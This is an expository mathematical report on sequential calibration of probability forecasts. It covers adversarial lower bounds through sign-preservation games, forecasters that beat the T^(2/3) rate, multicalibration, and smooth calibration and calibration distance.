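Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin every day to decide whether it rains. A forecaster who always announces 50% has a single bin, and its gap is the number of rainy days minus T/2. The size of this gap averages about 0.4√T, or 400 after a million days.

Other forecasts can't reduce the error by more than half. Let D be the expected sum, over all days, of the distance between the forecast and 50%. Forecasts below 50% are too low on average and forecasts above 50% are too high, so the expected error is at least D. The error is also at least the absolute value of the sum of all gaps. That sum differs from the number of rainy days minus T/2 by at most the total distance of the forecasts from 50%, so the expected error is at least 0.4√T − D. The larger of these two bounds is at least 0.2√T for any D.

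### Why more was hard to prove

To force a larger error, the adversary has to get the forecaster to use many bins, because random gaps in separate bins don't cancel. The adversary from the section on Hart's proof does this to an honest forecaster by using a different chance of rain in each of T^(1/3) periods, which leads to an error of order T^(2/3). But a forecaster who announces the overall average every day has an error of only about √T against this adversary.

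A forecaster who has already used several bins can also repair them later. In an example from Qiao and Valiant, a fair coin decides the weather for the first third of the time, then it always rains for a third, and then it stays dry for a third. Suppose this lasts 300 days and the forecaster announces 50% on the first 100. If 45 of those are rainy, the gap is −5. The forecaster knows that it will rain on each of the next 100 days, but announces 50% on the first ten of them. Each of these ten days adds 0.5 to the gap, which brings it to zero. The forecaster then announces 100% before rainy days and 0% before dry days, and finishes with no calibration error. If 55 of the first 100 days had been rainy, the forecaster would have waited for the dry period and announced 50% on ten of those days.

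Forecast hedging can reduce calibration error without any knowledge of the weather. For example, if the 30% bin has a gap of −2 and the 70% bin a gap of +2, choosing between the two forecasts by coin toss lowers the error by 0.2 on average, whether or not it rains. An adversary who wants errors to last therefore has to keep positive gaps at low forecasts and negative gaps at high ones.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, warn that forecasters may deliberately bias their predictions when a score rewards misreporting. Lower bounds are difficult to prove because the proof has to cover every way of misreporting. Qiao and Valiant handled this with two techniques they call early stopping and sidestepping.

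### Early stopping

A forecaster who always announces the overall average has a small error at the end but a very large one along the way. In the version with a million days, the chance of rain rises from 1% to 100%, by one percentage point every 10,000 days. The average chance over the first 250,000 days is 13%, so about 32,500 of them are rainy. A forecaster who announces 50.5% every day has predicted 126,250 rainy days by then, so the actual count minus the predicted count is about −94,000.

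The adversary can stop the experiment at this point and keep the weather dry for the remaining 750,000 days. No gap can rise on a dry day, so the gap of −94,000 can't move back toward zero.

The same trick works when the error is spread over many bins. If the calibration error reaches B, either the positive gaps or the negative gaps add up to at least B/2 in absolute value. If the positive gaps do, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on. Rain never lowers a gap, so the positive gaps still add up to at least B/2 at the end. If the negative gaps do, the adversary keeps it dry, which never raises a gap, so at least half of the error remains in either case.

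So to prove a lower bound, we only need to show that the error becomes large at some time, not necessarily at the end. This rules out the constant forecast, because a forecaster who stays far from the true chances for too long makes the error large.

### Sidestepping

In sidestepping, the adversary chooses the next chance of rain so as to prevent the forecaster from repairing small random gaps one at a time. Early stopping doesn't prevent these repairs.

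Suppose the adversary sets a 50% chance of rain for many days, and the forecaster truthfully announces 50%. If it rains on more than half of those days, the adversary raises the chance to 75%. If it rains on fewer than half, the adversary lowers the chance to 25%. In the first case, announcing 50% again would widen the gap on average, because it has already rained too often for that forecast and rain is now more likely. After a period at 75%, the adversary moves to 87.5% or 62.5%, depending on whether it rained more or less than 75% of the time when the forecast was 75%. Both chances are above 50%, so the forecaster still can't expect to narrow the gap at 50% by announcing 50%.

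Every random gap survives under this rule, but the range of safe chances halves each period, so after about log₂ T periods it is narrower than 1/T. The forecaster can then announce a single value for the rest of the game, since rounding by 1/T a day adds at most 1 to the total error. In a game of a million days, this happens after about 20 periods. With so few periods, the error is at most of order √(T log T), only slightly more than coin tosses give.

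Qiao and Valiant therefore stopped trying to preserve every gap. Their adversary uses many more periods and accepts that the forecaster will repair some gaps, as long as enough remain.

### The sign-preservation game

To find out how many gaps can last, Qiao and Valiant reduced the problem to a game on a row of cells. Each cell stands for a possible chance of rain, increasing from left to right. The two players are now usually called the pointer and the labeler.

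In each round, the pointer chooses an empty cell, and the labeler, who sees the choice, puts a plus or a minus in it. The new sign removes every plus to its right and every minus to its left. The pointer may stop at any time and wants as many signs as possible to remain, while the labeler wants as few. In this original version, the pointer can't choose a cell again after its sign is removed, but a later variant allows it.

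A plus marks a bin in which it rained more often than forecast. The forecaster can correct the excess only when the chance of rain is lower than the bin's forecast, so a later move to the left of a plus removes it. A minus marks a bin in which it rained less often than forecast, and a later move to its right removes it.

Here is a game on four cells, which could stand for chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

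| Round | Move | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plus in cell 2 | | + | | |
| 2 | plus in cell 4 | | + | | + |
| 3 | minus in cell 3 | | + | − | removed |

In weather terms, it first rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% chance of rain, and then on more than 80% of the days with an 80% chance. The chance then dropped to 60%. If the gap at 80% was +40, the forecaster could remove it by announcing 80% on about 200 of the days with a 60% chance, since each of them lowers the gap by 0.2 on average. The forecaster can't remove the gap at 40% this way, because announcing 40% on these days would widen it on average.

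The pointer stops here, and two signs remain. If the labeler had put a minus in cell 4, the move to cell 3 would not have removed it, and three signs would remain.

On four cells, the pointer can always secure two signs. The pointer chooses cell 2 first, then cell 3 if the sign was a plus or cell 1 if it was a minus. Going through the possible plays shows that the labeler can always keep the pointer from securing a third.

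On larger boards, the pointer can keep halving the board, as in the simple form of sidestepping. It starts in the middle, continues on the right after a plus and on the left after a minus, and never loses a sign. This gives eight signs in eight rounds on a board of 255 cells, and each further sign requires a board about twice as large.

Qiao and Valiant get more signs by nesting one game inside another. Take 255 groups of 255 cells each, or 65,025 cells. The pointer treats each group as one large cell and plays the halving game on the groups. Each move in this outer game is a complete eight-round game inside the chosen group, after which the group gets the sign that the majority of its eight signs have. If that sign is a plus, all later moves are in groups further to the right, so the pluses in this group survive. At least four of the eight signs agree with the majority. In the last group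 all eight remain, because nothing comes after it. The pointer therefore ends with at least

7 × 4 + 8 = 36

signs out of 64. Halving alone would have given 15 on a board of this size.

Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of cells by 255, the number of rounds by 8 and the number of surviving signs by at least 4.5. On a board with k cells, the pointer can thus play about k^α rounds and keep about k^β signs, where

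α = log 8 / log 255 ≈ 0.375 and β = log 4.5 / log 255 ≈ 0.271.

The number of surviving signs now grows like a power of k, whereas halving alone gives only log₂ k.

### From surviving signs to calibration error

The adversary divides the T days into k^α blocks of equal length and plays one round of the game per block. To set the chance of rain, it splits the range from 1/3 to 2/3 into k equal intervals. If the pointer's strategy chooses cell j, then on each day of the block it rains with probability equal to the midpoint of the j-th interval. At the end of the block, the adversary separately adds up the positive and negative gaps of all forecasts in that interval. Cell j gets a plus if the positive gaps are larger in total and a minus otherwise.

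Suppose first that the forecaster mostly announces values inside the right interval. A block has T/k^α days, so chance produces a gap of about √(T/k^α), apart from a logarithmic factor. If the sign survives, every later chance of rain lies on the side where repairs fail. Each later forecast in the interval then moves the gap away from zero by at least 1/(6k) on average, so the forecaster is very unlikely to undo much of it. With k^β surviving signs, the total error is about

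k^β × √(T/k^α).

The forecaster may instead spend at least half of a block announcing values outside the interval. Each of these forecasts is off by at least 1/(6k) on average. The calibration error can still fall during the block, because the misses may repair old gaps. Qiao and Valiant therefore follow a different total, the sum of the gaps below the interval minus the sum of the gaps above it. Each forecast outside the interval raises this total by at least 1/(6k) on average, whether or not it repairs anything. The calibration error is never smaller than the size of the total. If the total rises by 100 during a block, it must have been −50 or lower at the start or +50 or higher at the end, so the calibration error was at least 50 at one of those times. The adversary can then stop early and preserve half of it. This costs the forecaster about

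T/k^(α+1).

The forecaster can choose whichever of the two is cheaper, so the adversary picks k to make them equal. This happens when k is T^(1/(α+2β+2)), and the error is then of order

T^((2β+1)/(α+2β+2)) ≈ T^0.5287,

apart from a factor of √(log T). Rounding the exponent down to 0.528 absorbs that factor. (The fraction in the statement of Qiao and Valiant's main theorem is different and gives 0.66, but this is a misprint. The formula above comes from the theorem they actually prove about the game.)

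The adversary uses about T^0.13 blocks, and about T^0.09 of them leave a lasting gap. Both numbers grow very slowly with T. After a million days, T^0.528 is only about 1.5 times √T, ignoring constants. The constants in the proof are tiny, so the new bound exceeds the coin-tossing bound of 0.2√T only once T reaches about 10^200. The result therefore matters for the theory of growth rates, but for any record a forecaster could compile, it adds nothing to what coin tosses already imply.

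### A sharper link between the game and calibration

Qiao and Valiant's method could not have given a lower bound of T^(2/3), even with a perfect strategy for the pointer. If a fixed share of the signs survived k rounds on k cells, α and β would both be 1, and the exponent would be only 3/5.

The reason is that their proof counts the cost of dishonest forecasts in only one block. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, count it in every block that leaves a surviving sign. Their adversary ends a block when enough error has built up either inside the interval or outside it, and each surviving sign then represents that amount of error. This makes dishonesty more expensive, so the adversary can use a finer grid of chances. The exponent becomes

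(β + 1)/(α + 2),

which would be 2/3 if α and β were both 1. With Qiao and Valiant's values, it is already about 0.535.

Dagan and colleagues also found a better strategy for the pointer, which raises the lower bound to T^0.54389. Unlike the earlier strategies, it does not use the labeler's signs.

### An adversary who never looks at the forecasts

An example with four cells shows the idea. The pointer tosses a coin to choose between cells 2 and 3, then another to choose between cells 1 and 4. The second cell is equally likely to be left or right of the first, so the first sign remains with probability 1/2, whichever sign the labeler chose. The second sign always remains. On average 1.5 signs remain, compared with 2 for a pointer who responds to the labeler's signs.

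In the general strategy, each round has a string of d digits, with a fixed number z of zeros and ones elsewhere. The rounds follow the dictionary order of their strings. The pointer tosses a coin to turn each 1 into +1 or −1, using the same toss for rounds whose strings agree up to that place. The resulting string of −1s, 0s and +1s identifies the cell, and the cells are also in dictionary order. For d = 2 and z = 1, the rounds are 01 and 10, which gives the game on four cells.

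At the first place where a round's string differs from a later round's, the earlier string has a 0 and the later one a 1. The coin for that place decides whether the later cell is to the right or left of the earlier one. The earlier string has only z zeros, so z coins determine the direction of all later moves. The probability that all z coins favour the survival of a given sign is 2^(−z). This holds at every stage, whatever moves came before.

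For the weather, the adversary draws the whole list of cells before the first day and converts them into chances of rain between 25% and 75%, one for each block. Write n for the number of cells, s for the number of blocks, and ε for the probability 2^(−z). If the forecaster announces something far from the true chance, the miss is of order at least 1/n on average. If the forecaster stays close to it, random variation over a block of T/s days adds about √(T/s), which is √(s/T) per day. In both cases, the error has a probability of at least ε of never being repairable. Dagan and colleagues turn this into a proof that each day adds at least a constant times

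ε × min(1/n, √(s/T))

to the expected final error, whatever the forecaster does. They obtain the largest exponent when about 15% of the digits are zeros. There are then about T^0.174 blocks, and ε is about T^(−0.043).

This adversary is oblivious, while Qiao and Valiant's is adaptive and uses the forecasts to choose the next chance of rain and to decide when to stop early. Qiao and Valiant conjectured that random choices could replace both uses. Dagan and colleagues confirmed that an oblivious adversary can force errors above √T, so such errors can occur even when the weather, like real weather, doesn't react to the forecasts. Their bound is also higher than the earlier one for adaptive adversaries.

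The bound also applies to a forecaster who knows the exact distribution P from which the adversary draws the weather. By Dawid's theorem, this forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, but their expected calibration error still can't grow more slowly than T^0.54389.

This works only if the chances of rain are themselves random, because a forecaster who knew them in advance could again announce their average every day. Here the forecaster doesn't know the average until most of the blocks are over.

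### The gap that remains

The best lower bound in July 2026 was still T^0.54389, according to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026), and nobody has proved a higher one for adaptive adversaries. Dai and Fishelson (2026) prove the best explicit guarantee for forecasters, T^0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) show that the rate is exactly √T for an error that treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, so the part above √T depends on putting those forecasts in separate bins.

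Multicalibration, a stricter problem, shows how much forecasters gain from misreporting. The forecaster has to be calibrated within several groups of days at once, and the error is the largest error in any group. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3), which matches the best guarantees up to logarithmic factors.

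In this proof, the forecaster is told every morning the true chance of rain, which cycles through about T^(1/3) values between 25% and 75%. Days fall into three groups, depending on whether the forecast is well above, well below, or close to the true chance. Forecasts that are too high all miss in the same direction on average, so their errors can't cancel within their group, and the same is true of forecasts that are too low. A forecaster who often misreports the true chance therefore builds up a large error in one of the first two groups. A forecaster who is mostly honest needs about T^(1/3) bins, and the random gaps between forecasts and outcomes in the third group add up to order T^(2/3).

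Under ordinary calibration, announcing the average every day would keep the error to about √T in the same weather.

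## Forecasters that beat the T^(2/3) rate

Misreporting the chance of rain can also help against an adversary who chooses the weather to maximize the calibration error. In June 2024, Dagan and colleagues proved that some forecaster can keep the expected error to order T^(2/3−c), for a constant c above zero, whatever the adversary does. Nobody had lowered the T^(2/3) bound since Foster and Vohra's first work on the problem.

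Like Hart, they begin with a forecaster who knows the adversary's probabilities. Hart's forecaster rounds each probability to the nearest permitted forecast, but theirs sometimes rounds the other way so that the resulting gap will be easier to cancel later. The forecaster chooses the direction by following a strategy for the labeler in Qiao and Valiant's sign-preservation game.

### The game with reuse

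As in Qiao and Valiant's game, the pointer chooses an empty cell in each round and the labeler puts a plus or a minus in it. The new sign can remove minuses to its left and pluses to its right. Dagan and colleagues also let the pointer return to a cell that has lost its sign, just as the chance of rain may return to an earlier value, and let the labeler leave removable signs in place. They call this game sign preservation with reuse, and write opt(n, s) for the number of signs that remain after at most s rounds on n cells when both sides play optimally.

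A simple labeler always puts minuses in the left half of the board and pluses in the right half. Here is a game on four cells.

| Round | Move | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minus in cell 2 | | − | | |
| 2 | minus in cell 1 | − | − | | |
| 3 | plus in cell 3 | removed | removed | + | |
| 4 | plus in cell 4 | | | + | + |
| 5 | minus in cell 1 | − | | removed | removed |

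Every move in the right half removes all the minuses on the left, and every move in the left half removes all the pluses on the right. So the board never holds more than n/2 signs, however long the game lasts. The pointer can reach n/2 by filling the right half from left to right.

Halving the number of signs would not change the rate at which calibration error grows. Dagan and colleagues proved a link between the game and calibration that works in both directions:

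- If opt(n, n) is O(n^(1−ε)) for some ε above zero, then some forecaster guarantees an expected calibration error of O(T^(2/3−ε/18)).
- If opt(n, n) grew in proportion to n, an adversary could force an error of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

A forecaster can therefore beat T^(2/3) by a power of T if some labeler can keep the number of surviving signs to O(n^β) for some β < 1. If no such labeler existed, T^(2/3) would be essentially the best possible rate.

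### Why splitting the board just fails

If doubling the size of the board multiplied the number of surviving signs by at most 1.9, a board with n = 2^k cells would keep at most 1.9^k ≈ n^0.926 signs. Even a small reduction by the labeler is therefore enough to bring the exponent below 1, as long as it recurs every time the board doubles.

Dagan and colleagues aim to show that after t moves on n cells, at most n^α t^β pluses and n^α t^β minuses remain, up to a constant factor. If α + β < 1, setting t = n gives the power of n they need.

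The obvious strategy is to run a separate copy of the labeler in each half of the board, and to split those halves in the same way, down to single cells. If the pointer makes half of its moves in each half, the two copies together leave at most

2 × (n/2)^α × (t/2)^β = 2^(1−α−β) × n^α t^β

signs of each type. With α = β = 0.49, the factor 2^(1−α−β) is about 1.014, so the bound is only 1.4% higher than it should be. But the same excess arises at every level of splitting. Over log₂ n levels, it grows to n^0.02, which takes a bound of n^0.98 back to n.

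This strategy does work if the pointer makes at least two thirds of its moves in one half. Since t^β grows more slowly than t, an uneven split gives a lower total than an even one. For α = β = 0.49, the factor falls from 1.014 to just under 1.

For more even splits, the labeler has to use the fact that moves in one half remove signs from the other. Suppose that, in each half, the pointer makes at least t/6 moves before one of its moves in the other half. The later move on the left removes all the pluses produced by the earlier moves on the right, and the later move on the right removes all the minuses produced by the earlier moves on the left. For each type of sign, at least a sixth of the moves then leave none behind. This lowers both totals by a constant factor, which is enough for the labeler.

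### Trading pluses for minuses

The hardest pointer for the labeler makes the first half of its moves on the left and the rest on the right. Its first move on the right removes every minus on the left but leaves the pluses there. No later move goes to the left, so none removes all the pluses on the right. The labeler has saved many minuses and no pluses.

The labeler responds by favouring minuses on the right. Each copy of the labeler has an integer bias. Raising the bias by one multiplies the limit on surviving pluses by a fixed factor λ and divides the limit on minuses by λ, and lowering it by one does the reverse. A copy that covers a single cell marks it with a plus if its bias is zero or positive and a minus otherwise. Shifting the bias of a large copy therefore affects the signs that its smallest copies place.

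Suppose the pointer makes 50 moves on the left and then 50 on the right, and the labeler lowers the bias on the right after the first 25 moves there. Dagan and colleagues use λ = 1.5. To keep the numbers simple, take α close to 0 and β close to 1, so the limit is about one sign of each type per move.

| Limit on surviving signs | Left, 50 moves | Right, first 25 | Right, last 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
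| Pluses, bias unchanged | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Minuses, bias unchanged | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Pluses, bias lowered | 50 | 25 | 16.7 | 91.7 |
| Minuses, bias lowered | 0 | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The labeler has to keep both totals below 100. Without the change of bias, the total for pluses is exactly 100. With it, the labeler accepts more minuses, but their total stays below 100, and the total for pluses falls by about 8%. That drop leaves room to reduce β slightly, which brings α + β below 1.

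The labeler can't know when the pointer has left a half for good, so it counts the moves in each half. In the example, it lowers the bias on the right when the count there passes half the count on the left. If the pointer then returns to the left, that move removes all the pluses on the right, which is also enough of a reduction. If the counts become equal, the labeler starts again with fresh copies, leaving the signs on the board. Each completed stage lasts at least about twice as long as the one before, so the signs from early stages add little.

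Dagan and colleagues checked all these cases to prove that opt(n, n) is O(n^(1−ε)) for some ε > 0. They did not calculate a value for ε.

### From signs to forecasts

To use this in forecasting, suppose again that the forecaster knows q_t, the true probability of rain on day t. The rounding gap of a bin is the sum of q_t − p_t over its days. Ignoring constants, m permitted forecasts in Hart's proof give rounding gaps totaling up to about T/m, and chance adds about √(mT). Fewer permitted forecasts would reduce the chance part, but the forecaster would need a way to cancel some of the rounding.

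Suppose one cell of the board covers chances of rain between 40% and 45%, and the chance is 42%. If the labeler puts a plus in the cell, the forecaster announces 40%, and the rounding gap at 40% rises by 0.02 a day. If the labeler puts a minus, the forecaster announces 45%, and the rounding gap at 45% falls by 0.03 a day.

Suppose the labeler chose a plus and the chance later drops to 35%. The forecaster can announce 40% again, and each day it does so reduces the positive gap by 0.05. Dagan and colleagues call this "covering up" past errors, and it corresponds to removing signs in the game.

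A simplified adversary shows how much this saves. Suppose the adversary divides the T days into m equal periods and keeps the chance of rain fixed within each, and the board has m cells of width 1/m. A period lasts T/m days, and the forecast is off by at most 1/m on each of them, so the period adds at most T/m² to a rounding gap. If all m signs survived, the gaps would add up to T/m, as with ordinary rounding. If only m^(1−ε) survive, they add up to

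T/m^(1+ε).

For example, with a million days and 100 periods, each surviving sign stands for a gap of at most 100. The gaps total at most 10,000 if all 100 signs survive, and at most 6,000 if only 60 do.

The forecaster can then choose a smaller m than Hart's T^(1/3). The rounding part T/m^(1+ε) equals the chance part √(mT) when m is T^(1/(3+2ε)), and the error is then of order

T^((2+ε)/(3+2ε)).

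When ε = 0, the formula gives Hart's T^(2/3), and any ε above zero gives a lower exponent. Dai and Fishelson prove the formula for every adversary, provided the labeler has a bound of the form n^α t^β with α + β = 1 − ε.

### When the weather doesn't follow the rules of the game

A real adversary may return to a chance of rain whose cell still has a sign, which the pointer may not do. If the forecaster simply kept announcing the same number, the gap there could grow without any new sign appearing on the board. The forecaster therefore plays many games at once, on boards with wider or narrower cells, and each game has a limit on the size of its rounding gaps. In Dai and Fishelson's version, the forecaster takes these steps each day:

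1. If some game has a rounding gap larger than 1 that today's chance of rain allows the forecaster to reduce, announce the forecast that reduces it.
2. Otherwise, go through the games from wide cells to narrow ones, and find the first in which the cell containing q_t is below its limit. If this cell is empty, ask the labeler for a sign. Announce the left end of the cell for a plus and the right end for a minus.
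3. If the cell containing q_t is at its limit in every game, round q_t to the nearest point on a very fine grid.

The limits keep the number of different forecasts to about m, even though the finest grid has many more. The forecaster uses a narrow cell only after the wider cell around it has reached its limit. If a cell is one percentage point wide and has a limit of 100, its gap grows by at most 0.01 a day, so it needs at least 10,000 days to reach the limit.

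The proof must also limit the number of moves in each game, because more signs may survive in a longer game. If a new move immediately removes the sign that the previous move placed, the forecaster resets the labeler to its state before the previous move. After all such resets, the pointer can return to a cell only if the chance of rain has meanwhile been on both sides of it. When the chance was on one of those sides, the forecaster could reduce the gap in the corresponding cell of an earlier game. The forecaster gives priority to reducing gaps, so that gap must have fallen to 1 or less. It must then grow back to its limit, which takes many days, before the forecaster uses the later game's cell again.

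Dagan and colleagues need on the order of (log T)² games, and Dai and Fishelson reduce this to order log T. In both papers, the minimax theorem then shows that a forecaster who doesn't know q_t can achieve the same rate. As in Hart's proof, the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find this forecaster.

### A forecaster that runs in polynomial time

*Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, which Zihan Zhang posted in July 2026, replaces the minimax step with an explicit procedure. The forecaster makes up a probability x_t every day and gives it to Dagan and colleagues' procedure in place of the unknown q_t. That procedure keeps the rounding gaps small relative to whatever probabilities it receives. The forecaster can still fail if the made-up probabilities don't match the weather.

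To control this, the forecaster keeps a residual for each forecast p, the sum of y_t − x_t over the days with that forecast. Each morning, they consider every probability on a grid with spacing 1/√T, or a tenth of a percentage point for a million days. For each one, they calculate which forecast the procedure would announce and look up its residual. They then draw x_t at random, choosing the odds so that the expected product of the residual and y_t − x_t is close to zero or negative whether or not it rains.

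Suppose 30.0% leads to a forecast with a residual of +20, and 30.1% leads to one with a residual of −10. The forecaster can choose 30.0% with probability 1/3 and 30.1% with probability 2/3. If it rains, the expected product is

1/3 × 20 × 0.700 − 2/3 × 10 × 0.699 = 0.007,

and if it stays dry, the result is also 0.007. This is Foster and Hart's forecast hedging, with made-up probabilities in place of forecasts. As in their proof, the squared residuals add up to order T in expectation. If the procedure uses about m different forecasts, the absolute residuals therefore add up to order √(mT), which is the size of the chance part for a forecaster who knows q_t. The total error matches Dagan and colleagues' bound apart from a logarithmic factor.

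Zhang proves that the calculation takes at most order T^(7/2) log T steps. This is about 2 × 10^22 steps for a million rounds, ignoring constants, so the procedure is efficient only in theory. Zhang did not look for the fastest implementation, and in the proof the forecaster copies the entire state of all games for each probability it considers. Foster's simple table of bins is still far easier to use in practice, and its guarantee has almost the same exponent.

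### The first explicit exponent

In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first numerical exponent below 2/3. They proved that some forecaster guarantees an expected calibration error of

O(T^0.662942288).

Their labeler has two phases instead of Dagan and colleagues' four. In the first, separate copies play on the two halves of the board until the less used half has received at least 1.6% as many moves as the other, and also enough moves compared with all earlier stages. A new copy with a shifted bias then plays on the whole board for about 41% as many moves as the busier half received, and the labeler starts again. Dai and Fishelson also separately count the pluses in the left half and the minuses in the right half, because moves in the opposite half can't remove them. This gives a tighter bound on the signs that survive from one stage to the next.

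The simpler strategy allowed them to search for good settings by computer and then verify the best ones rigorously. They found that the number of surviving signs is at most of order

n^0.00825 × t^0.95746.

The exponents add up to about 0.9657, so ε is about 0.0343 and (2+ε)/(3+2ε) gives the exponent above. Dagan and colleagues' conversion would have given about 0.6648 from the same labeler. About half of the reduction below 2/3 therefore comes from the better conversion.

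The gain is small for records of any realistic length. T^0.662942288 is about 9,500 for a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3), and it falls to half of T^(2/3) only after about 10^81 rounds.

These comparisons ignore constants, and the constant in the proof's bound on surviving signs is about 2 × 10^20. When the number of moves equals the number of cells, this bound is lower than the obvious limit of one sign per cell only on boards with more than about 10^590 cells. Hart's guarantee is therefore better for any record that anyone could collect, although the new forecaster's actual error may be much smaller than its proven bound.

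Further tuning of this labeler will hardly help, since the best settings in Dai and Fishelson's search would have lowered the exponent by only another 6.3 × 10^(−9). A different labeler might do much better, but the formula can't give an exponent below about 0.617, because no labeler can achieve an ε above 0.631. That bound on ε holds because Dagan and colleagues' random pointer strategy can keep about n^0.369 signs on a board of n cells if a third of the digits in its strings are zeros. If the true rate is the lower bound of T^0.54389, reaching it would require a better way of turning signs into forecasts.

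### Calibration within several groups

Cancelling rounding gaps doesn't work in general for multicalibration, which measures calibration error separately for each group of days and takes the largest. The lower bound of order T^(2/3) for three groups, described in the previous section, comes from *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, which Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth posted in January 2026. Roth says in *Calibration in the Age of AI* (2026) that they wrote the paper with AI assistance.

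The groups in that proof depend on whether the forecast is well above, well below or close to the true chance of rain. In the earlier example, the forecaster announces 40% when the chance is 42% and later covers up the gap by announcing 40% when the chance is 35%. If both misses are large enough to count as misreports, the 42% days belong to the group with low forecasts and the 35% days to the group with high forecasts. Each group has its own gap at 40%, so the gaps no longer cancel.

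This lower bound separates multicalibration from ordinary calibration, for which a forecaster can guarantee a smaller power of T. Before Dagan and colleagues' work, it would not have shown a difference, because T^(2/3) was the best known guarantee for both problems. The proven difference between the exponents is only about 0.004, but a better forecaster for ordinary calibration would widen it.

No such separation exists for a fixed number of groups that depend only on information available before the forecast. Suppose the groups are weekends and winter days. The forecaster can run four copies of an ordinary calibration method, one each for winter weekends, other weekends, winter weekdays and other weekdays. Each day belongs to exactly one copy, and the forecaster knows which one before making the forecast. The error within each group is then at most the sum of the errors of the copies.

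With ten groups, the forecaster may need 1,024 copies. If each copy has an error of order n^0.663 over the n rounds it handles, the bound on the total error grows by a factor of about ten. This factor doesn't depend on T, so the rate stays the same. The method stops working when the number of groups grows with T, because each new group can double the number of possible combinations.

Collina and colleagues show that on the order of (log T)³ such groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3) again, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million days, this is about 2,600 groups, ignoring constants. The forecaster again knows the true chance of rain. The groups come from Walsh functions, which are patterns of +1 and −1 over the possible chances. Combinations of these patterns can express whether a chance is above or below a given number, so a forecaster who misreports too often builds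 up a large error in at least one group.

Many more groups would make the problem only slightly harder. Existing methods guarantee an error of order T^(2/3) × √(log k) for k groups, ignoring logarithmic factors in T, so if k grows like a power of T, the number of groups adds only another logarithmic factor.

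## Smooth calibration and its exact rate

The bounds in the last two sections are for calerr(T), which puts every distinct forecast in its own bin. Changes too small for any user to notice can therefore raise the error of correct 50% forecasts from zero to almost T/2.

Grouping forecasts into intervals only moves the problem to the borders between them. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two outcomes, 0 and 1, are equally common, and the forecast is slightly below 50% whenever the outcome is 0 and slightly above 50% whenever it is 1. With eleven equal intervals, both forecasts fall in the middle one and the score is zero. With ten, they fall on opposite sides of the border at 50% and the score is almost one half. The paper also cites experiments in which the number of intervals affected which of two machine-learning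 models looked better calibrated.

### Measuring the distance to calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, apply this idea to the forecasting game. The calibration distance is the smallest possible value of

Σ |p_t − q_t|,

where q_1, …, q_T can be any forecasts that would have had a calibration error of zero on the actual outcomes.

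In the ten-day table near the start of the report, five days had a 20% forecast and stayed dry, and five had a 40% forecast, with rain on four of them. The calibration error was 3. Changing each 20% forecast to 40% gives ten days at 40% with four rainy days, which is perfect calibration. This moves five forecasts by 0.2 each, so the calibration distance is at most 1. It can't be less than 1, because perfectly calibrated forecasts always add up to the number of rainy days, which is 4, and the original forecasts add up to 3.

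The calibration distance never exceeds calerr(T), because replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain in its bin moves the forecasts by exactly calerr(T) in total. Small changes in the forecasts also change the calibration distance only slightly.

The smooth calibration error is another measure with this property. It is the largest value of

Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t)

over all test functions f that take values between −1 and 1 and are 1-Lipschitz, which means that f(p) and f(p′) never differ by more than p and p′ do. Without the Lipschitz condition, f could be +1 at every forecast with a positive gap and −1 at every forecast with a negative gap, and the sum would be calerr(T). With the condition, f has to treat nearby forecasts almost alike, so their gaps can cancel. In the ten-day table, the gaps are −1 at 20% and +2 at 40%. The best test function is 1 at 40% and can fall only to 0.8 at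 20%, so the smooth calibration error is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

The smooth calibration error is at most twice the calibration distance. For perfectly calibrated forecasts q_t, the sum is zero for every f, because each bin has a gap of zero. Moving one forecast from q_t to p_t changes the value of f by at most |p_t − q_t| and the miss by the same amount, so the sum changes by at most 2|p_t − q_t|.

A bound in the other direction is harder. Błasiok and colleagues show that the smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the lower calibration distance, a distance that allows a day to be split into parts that move to different forecasts. Splitting can greatly reduce the total change needed to calibrate the forecasts. Suppose the forecast is 49% on two days and 51% on two others, and each pair has one wet day and one dry day. Without splitting, the smallest total change is 0.04, from moving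 all four forecasts to 50%. With splitting, moving 2% of the wet day at 49% up to 51%, and 2% of the dry day at 51% down to 49%, is enough to make the frequencies of rain match the forecasts. The total change is then 0.0008.

This difference matters less over a long record. Qiao and Zheng proved that the two distances never differ by more than order √T. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance*, lowered this bound to 41T^(1/3) and built records with a difference of at least T^(1/3)/1000 by repeating the four-day pattern around many different fractions. The smooth calibration error and the calibration distance can therefore differ by constant factors and a term of order T^(1/3), but a rate of √T for one implies the same rate for the other. The smooth calibration error is easier to analyse but harder to interpret than the calibration distance. *Computational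 and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) shows that the calibration distance can be computed exactly in order T⁴ steps.

### When nearby forecasts shouldn't cancel

Smooth calibration misses some errors that users would care about. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, imagine 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, of which 10 are rainy, and 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%, of which 80 are rainy. It rains on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 30% carries it on 190 dry days and is without it on 80 rainy ones.

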